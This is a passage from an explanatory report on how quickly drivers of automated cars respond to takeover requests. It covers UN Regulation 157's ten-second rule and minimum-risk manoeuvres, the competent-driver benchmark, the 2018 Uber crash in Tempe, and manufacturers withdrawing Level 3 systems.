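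The experiments also underrepresent sleepy drivers. Half an hour or more with nothing to do can make anyone drowsy, but Gold's drivers had a demanding task and waited only 14 minutes. Zhang and colleagues could not analyse drowsiness or the length of the drive because too few studies reported them. In the few experiments where drivers had their eyes closed before the request, they responded on average 1.2 seconds later than alert drivers with no other task. Feldhütter found that tired drivers given 5 seconds to take over braked harder, steered worse and had a higher risk of crashing than alert ones.

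Results from real roads are mixed, but drivers in some road tests responded faster than drivers in simulators, and became faster still over several rides. Favarò collected 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The overall average was 1.14 seconds, less than half of Zhang's. However, these were probably trained test drivers who were watching the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly an owner reading a magazine would respond.

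In Swedish experiments, all the drivers who had been using automation responded to the request to take over and to the hazards that followed. On a test track, drivers went slightly faster and accelerated slightly harder after using automation, but it affected their driving less than it had in simulators. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the setting was more realistic or because there was a longer delay between the request and the hazard. If the delay was the reason, the result supports giving drivers more time rather than assuming that they will be more alert on real roads.

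People do not always respond at all. In a study by the German vehicle inspection company DEKRA, participants took an average of 5.1 seconds to put their hands on the wheel. DEKRA's *great need for research into human takeover from automated driving* also reports that four people did not try to take control. A few more seconds might not have helped them.

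## Automated cars: the ten-second rule and what the car does if nobody responds

If the driver of an automated car doesn't respond to a request to resume control, the car needs a way to end the journey by itself. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out how. It covers Level 3 cars that keep to their lane on motorway-like roads, where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and a barrier separates the two directions of traffic. The regulation came into force in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, which rose to 130 km/h in January 2023. The United Nations lists 57 parties to it.

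### From the request to a standstill

The car must make a takeover request when it is about to reach the limits of what it can handle. For a planned event, such as the driver's motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, the car makes the request as soon as it detects the problem. A fault in the system, an unfastened seat belt or a driver who leaves the seat for more than a second also triggers a request.

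| Time since the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Gives a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and stops any film or game on its own screens |
| By 4 s | Strengthens the warning, which must now include a signal the driver can feel |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre, in which it turns on the hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s² |
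| At a standstill | Keeps the hazard lights on and switches the automation off until the next engine start |

The car keeps driving itself during the first ten seconds, though it may slow down. The driver can resume control at any point, even while the car is stopping. They can override the system by steering, braking or accelerating. Otherwise, the car must confirm that the driver is paying attention as well as touching the wheel, for example by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. This test is stricter than the one in experiments that measure response time only until a hand reaches the wheel.

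If the car keeps a steady speed $v$ for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², it travels a distance of

$$d = 10v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 4}$$

At 130 km/h, the car travels 524 metres during the ten-second wait and the stop that follows, so the takeover request has to come at least that far before a planned exit. Stopping takes 9 seconds, which gives the driver about 19 seconds in all. At 60 km/h, the distance is 201 metres and the total time is 14 seconds.

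A driver who has fallen asleep may get much longer than ten seconds. The car monitors signs such as blinking, head movements and use of the controls, and must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two of these signs have indicated in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. It may then warn the driver for up to 15 seconds before it makes a takeover request. A car that used the full 30, 15 and 10 seconds would drive for 55 seconds, or 2 km at 130 km/h, before it began to stop. That is acceptable only if the car can drive safely during that time.

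### When the car doesn't wait

If a lorry sheds its load 80 metres ahead of a car travelling at 130 km/h, the car will reach the load in 2.2 seconds unless it brakes, so it can't wait ten seconds for the driver to respond. To stop in time, it has to brake immediately at more than 8 m/s².

The regulation therefore has a second set of rules for imminent collisions, which it defines as those that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent. The car has to brake at once, as hard as necessary, or swerve if that is at least as safe. For a stationary obstacle, these rules apply once the time to collision falls below $v/(2 \times 5)$, which is 3.6 seconds at 130 km/h and 1.7 seconds at 60 km/h.

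| Situation | What the car does | Time the driver is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Planned or unplanned event | Makes a request and keeps driving | 10 s before the car starts to stop |
| Severe failure of the car or its automation | May start to stop at once | None |
| Imminent collision | Brakes or swerves at once | None |

According to the regulation's introduction, the driver can override the system at any time, but the detailed rules limit this. During an emergency manoeuvre, the car may delay switching off until the danger has passed, and it may weaken or ignore a driver's input that would cause a collision. British reactor operators face a similar restriction.

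The car also has to deal with hazards while it waits for the driver to respond, which makes it safer than the cars in many experiments. In Gold's experiment at BMW, the driver was travelling at 120 km/h and had to avoid a crash 167 metres ahead. A car approved under Regulation 157 must be able to stop for a blocked lane by itself. At that speed and distance, it would need to brake at 3.3 m/s², which doesn't count as an emergency.

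After a severe failure, such as one in the brakes or an essential computer, the car may be unable to meet the regulation's requirements, and it only has to "aim" at a safe handover. The driver is then a real safety backup but has no guaranteed time to respond.

### Why ten seconds?

The regulation does not explain its choice of ten seconds. The figure may come from a 2015 literature survey by Radlmayr and Bengler. *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?*, by Wintersberger, Green and Riener, cites the survey as finding that transitions of up to ten seconds suit most situations. Nothing confirms that the regulators relied on this survey, and "most situations" would be a weak basis for a legal minimum. Recent proposals to amend the regulation, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, concern how authorities share information about approvals and would not change the ten-second figure.

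Ten seconds is much longer than the 2.7-second average across the experiments on driver takeover, but some drivers took more than 20 seconds or never responded.

But a late response usually has milder consequences here than in the earlier cases. A pilot who starts to abort a takeoff after V1 may run off the runway, but if a driver doesn't respond within ten seconds, the car slows to a stop. The period therefore doesn't have to be long enough for 99.9% of drivers. If it is too short, the main effect is that more cars stop on motorways.

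That drawback could still be considerable. Suppose 100,000 cars each make one request a week and drivers miss one in 1,000. Cars would begin to stop about 5,200 times a year. A car may drive itself at more than 60 km/h only if it can also change lanes during a minimum-risk manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder. Slower cars may stop in their lane, and a faster one may have to do the same if the next lane is full. The drivers behind then have to notice a stationary car and respond in time.

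### The competent driver as a benchmark

Human response times have a second use in the regulation, as a standard for the machine. Where the regulation sets no specific test, the car has to handle a hazard at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". An annex offers two models of this driver as guidance. In the simpler one, the driver responds to another car cutting in as follows:

- The driver notices the other car once it is more than 37.5 cm from the centre of its lane.
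- Judging the risk takes 0.4 seconds.
- Starting to brake takes another 0.75 seconds.
- Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s².

If this driver could have avoided the collision, it counts as preventable. (In the other model, the driver anticipates the danger and brakes in proportion to it.)

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h when a car doing 30 km/h starts to move into its lane. The gap closes at 8.3 metres a second until the model driver brakes.

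| Time since the drift became noticeable | Model driver | Gap closed so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s | Has judged the risk | 3.3 m |
| 1.15 s | Starts to brake | 9.6 m |
| 1.75 s | Reaches full braking | 14.1 m |
| 2.55 s | Has slowed to 30 km/h | 16.5 m |

The model driver avoids the collision if the gap was more than 16.5 metres when the drift became noticeable.

For this type of hazard the regulation also sets a binding test. The car must avoid the collision if the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and the time to collision satisfies

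$$\text{TTC} > \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the closing speed in metres per second. The test applies at the moment the other car's front wheel is 30 cm over the lane marking. In the example, the threshold is 1.04 seconds, or 8.7 metres. If the drift became noticeable 0.72 seconds earlier, the gap at that point was 14.7 metres, so the test is slightly stricter than the model driver.

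A machine that braked as soon as the drift became noticeable would need only 7 metres. The regulation states that automated cars may prevent some collisions that people can't, but it does not require them to do so in this case. Some leniency is reasonable because a car that braked whenever a neighbouring vehicle drifted 38 cm would brake far too often.

The model driver's 1.15 seconds is close to the 1.0 to 1.3 seconds that Summala reported for drivers who met an unexpected obstacle. A longer time would make the standard easier to meet, even though it would look more cautious. If the model driver took 1.5 seconds to start braking, the gap needed would rise to 19.5 metres, and more collisions would count as unpreventable. Regulators should assume a quick person when they use one as the benchmark for a machine, although they should assume a slow person when safety depends on that person's response.

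### Tempe, 2018

Uber's test cars handled emergencies in almost the opposite way to Regulation 157. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of them killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 70 km/h. It had one operator, whose job was to watch the road and intervene if necessary. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

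| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification changed repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | The system recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay, without an alert |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, an alert sounded and the system planned to slow down gradually |
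| 0.02 | The operator turned the wheel, with the car at 63 km/h |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the system changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving into the car's path.

Uber added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay applied when avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very abrupt change in braking. During the delay, the system checked the hazard and the operator could take control. If braking at up to 7 m/s² could still prevent the collision after the delay, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. Regulation 157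 requires a car to act by itself once braking at 5 m/s² is not enough to avoid a collision, whereas Uber's car delayed its response once 7 m/s² was not enough.

The operator had 0.2 seconds to respond after the alert. She would have had 1.2 seconds if the system had alerted her as soon as it recognised the emergency, but it gave her no signal for the first second. About 19 minutes earlier, she had taken control 3 seconds after an alert that the automation was switching off. That is an ordinary response time, but far longer than the design allowed in an emergency.

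In practice, Uber was relying on the operator to spot the danger unaided. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding, and would probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe. This operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, since people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse as it becomes more reliable. Uber had made such distraction more likely about five months earlier by removing the second operator from its cars. It also rarely checked recordings from the cameras facing its operators.

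Even 1.2 seconds before impact, braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed from 63 to about 28 km/h, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up. The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the collision, but Uber had it switch off during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the standard system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. It avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations without any help from the driver, and hit the pedestrian at less than 16 km/h in the other three. These results are optimistic because Volvo assumed perfect sensors. The automatic braking matters more than the warning, because an operator who needed 3 seconds to respond would have reacted too late to the warning as well.

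Uber later kept Volvo's braking on, phased out the delay and let its own system brake hard to reduce an impact. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber also told investigators its new software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the collision. If so, the biggest improvement came from predicting the pedestrian's path earlier, so that nobody would have needed to respond quickly.

### Cars on sale, and cars withdrawn

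Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot at the end of 2021, and BMW later offered a similar system, Personal Pilot L3, on its 7 Series. The regulation requires such cars to stop themselves if the driver does not respond to a request to take over.

Drive Pilot's operating limits made it easier to stop safely when the driver didn't respond. In the United States, it worked only up to 64 km/h, in congested motorway traffic, in clear daylight and on mapped roads. A car braking at 4 m/s² from 60 km/h stops in 35 metres, and the traffic around it is also slow. We can therefore learn little from these first systems about how safely a car could stop for an unresponsive driver at 130 km/h.

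The same limits made the systems hard to sell. Drive Pilot is priced at 5,000 to 9,000 euros in Germany, according to a Chinese news report, 快科技's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026). Mercedes left it out of the new S-Class in January 2026 and has also removed it from the updated EQS. BMW no longer offers its system on the facelifted 7 Series because of weak demand, although development continues, according to Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026). Stellantis shelved its system before putting it on sale.

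An earlier report from the same outlet, 快科技's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), attributes the retreat to narrow operating conditions, high costs, infrequent use and manufacturers' legal risk while the car is driving. None of these reasons concerns drivers failing to respond, so the retreat is not evidence that ten seconds was too short.

Mercedes now promotes a supervised system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, that works in cities as well as on motorways, but the driver remains responsible. King (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*, found it impressive for a "Level 2++" system. *UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024), which sets international rules for this kind of driver assistance, came into force in September 2024. Drivers using hands-free assistance must still watch the road.

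A supervised car can do more than Drive Pilot could, but it depends more on the driver's response time. The driver has to notice when the automation is making a mistake and respond in whatever time the hazard allows. The operator in Tempe was in the same position, although a production car normally keeps the automatic emergency braking that Uber had switched off.

### Doing without the driver

A Level 4 car doesn't need a person to respond. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a driverless car to put itself into a minimal-risk state if it cannot continue without breaking traffic rules. A remote supervisor can then approve a way for it to continue. The car has already stopped by then, so the supervisor has time to assess the situation.

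There is a strong argument for going straight to Level 4 cars, which don't rely on a driver to take over. Regulation 157 already requires the car to handle imminent collisions and to stop if the driver doesn't respond. If it can do both reliably, safety doesn't depend on the driver, who could even sleep. A driver who has been watching a film can't be relied on to make up for a car that fails at either. Mercedes plans to skip Level 3 for its next step in automation, though its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, expects Level 4 cars to enter production only after 2030.

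But drivers prevent many stops. In the example of 100,000 cars, drivers answered all but 5,200 of the 5.2 million requests in a year. Without drivers, the cars would have to handle all of those situations themselves or stop every time, which would mean 1,000 times as many stops. A person can steer through confusing roadworks or follow a police officer's hand signals, and doesn't have to do so within two seconds.

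This is a good reason to keep a driver for events the car can foresee, such as a motorway exit, but a much weaker reason to rely on one after a severe failure, when the regulation guarantees no time to respond. A second set of brakes, steering and sensors that can bring the car to a safe stop is a better remedy for such failures, even if the driver remains useful for the rest of the journey.
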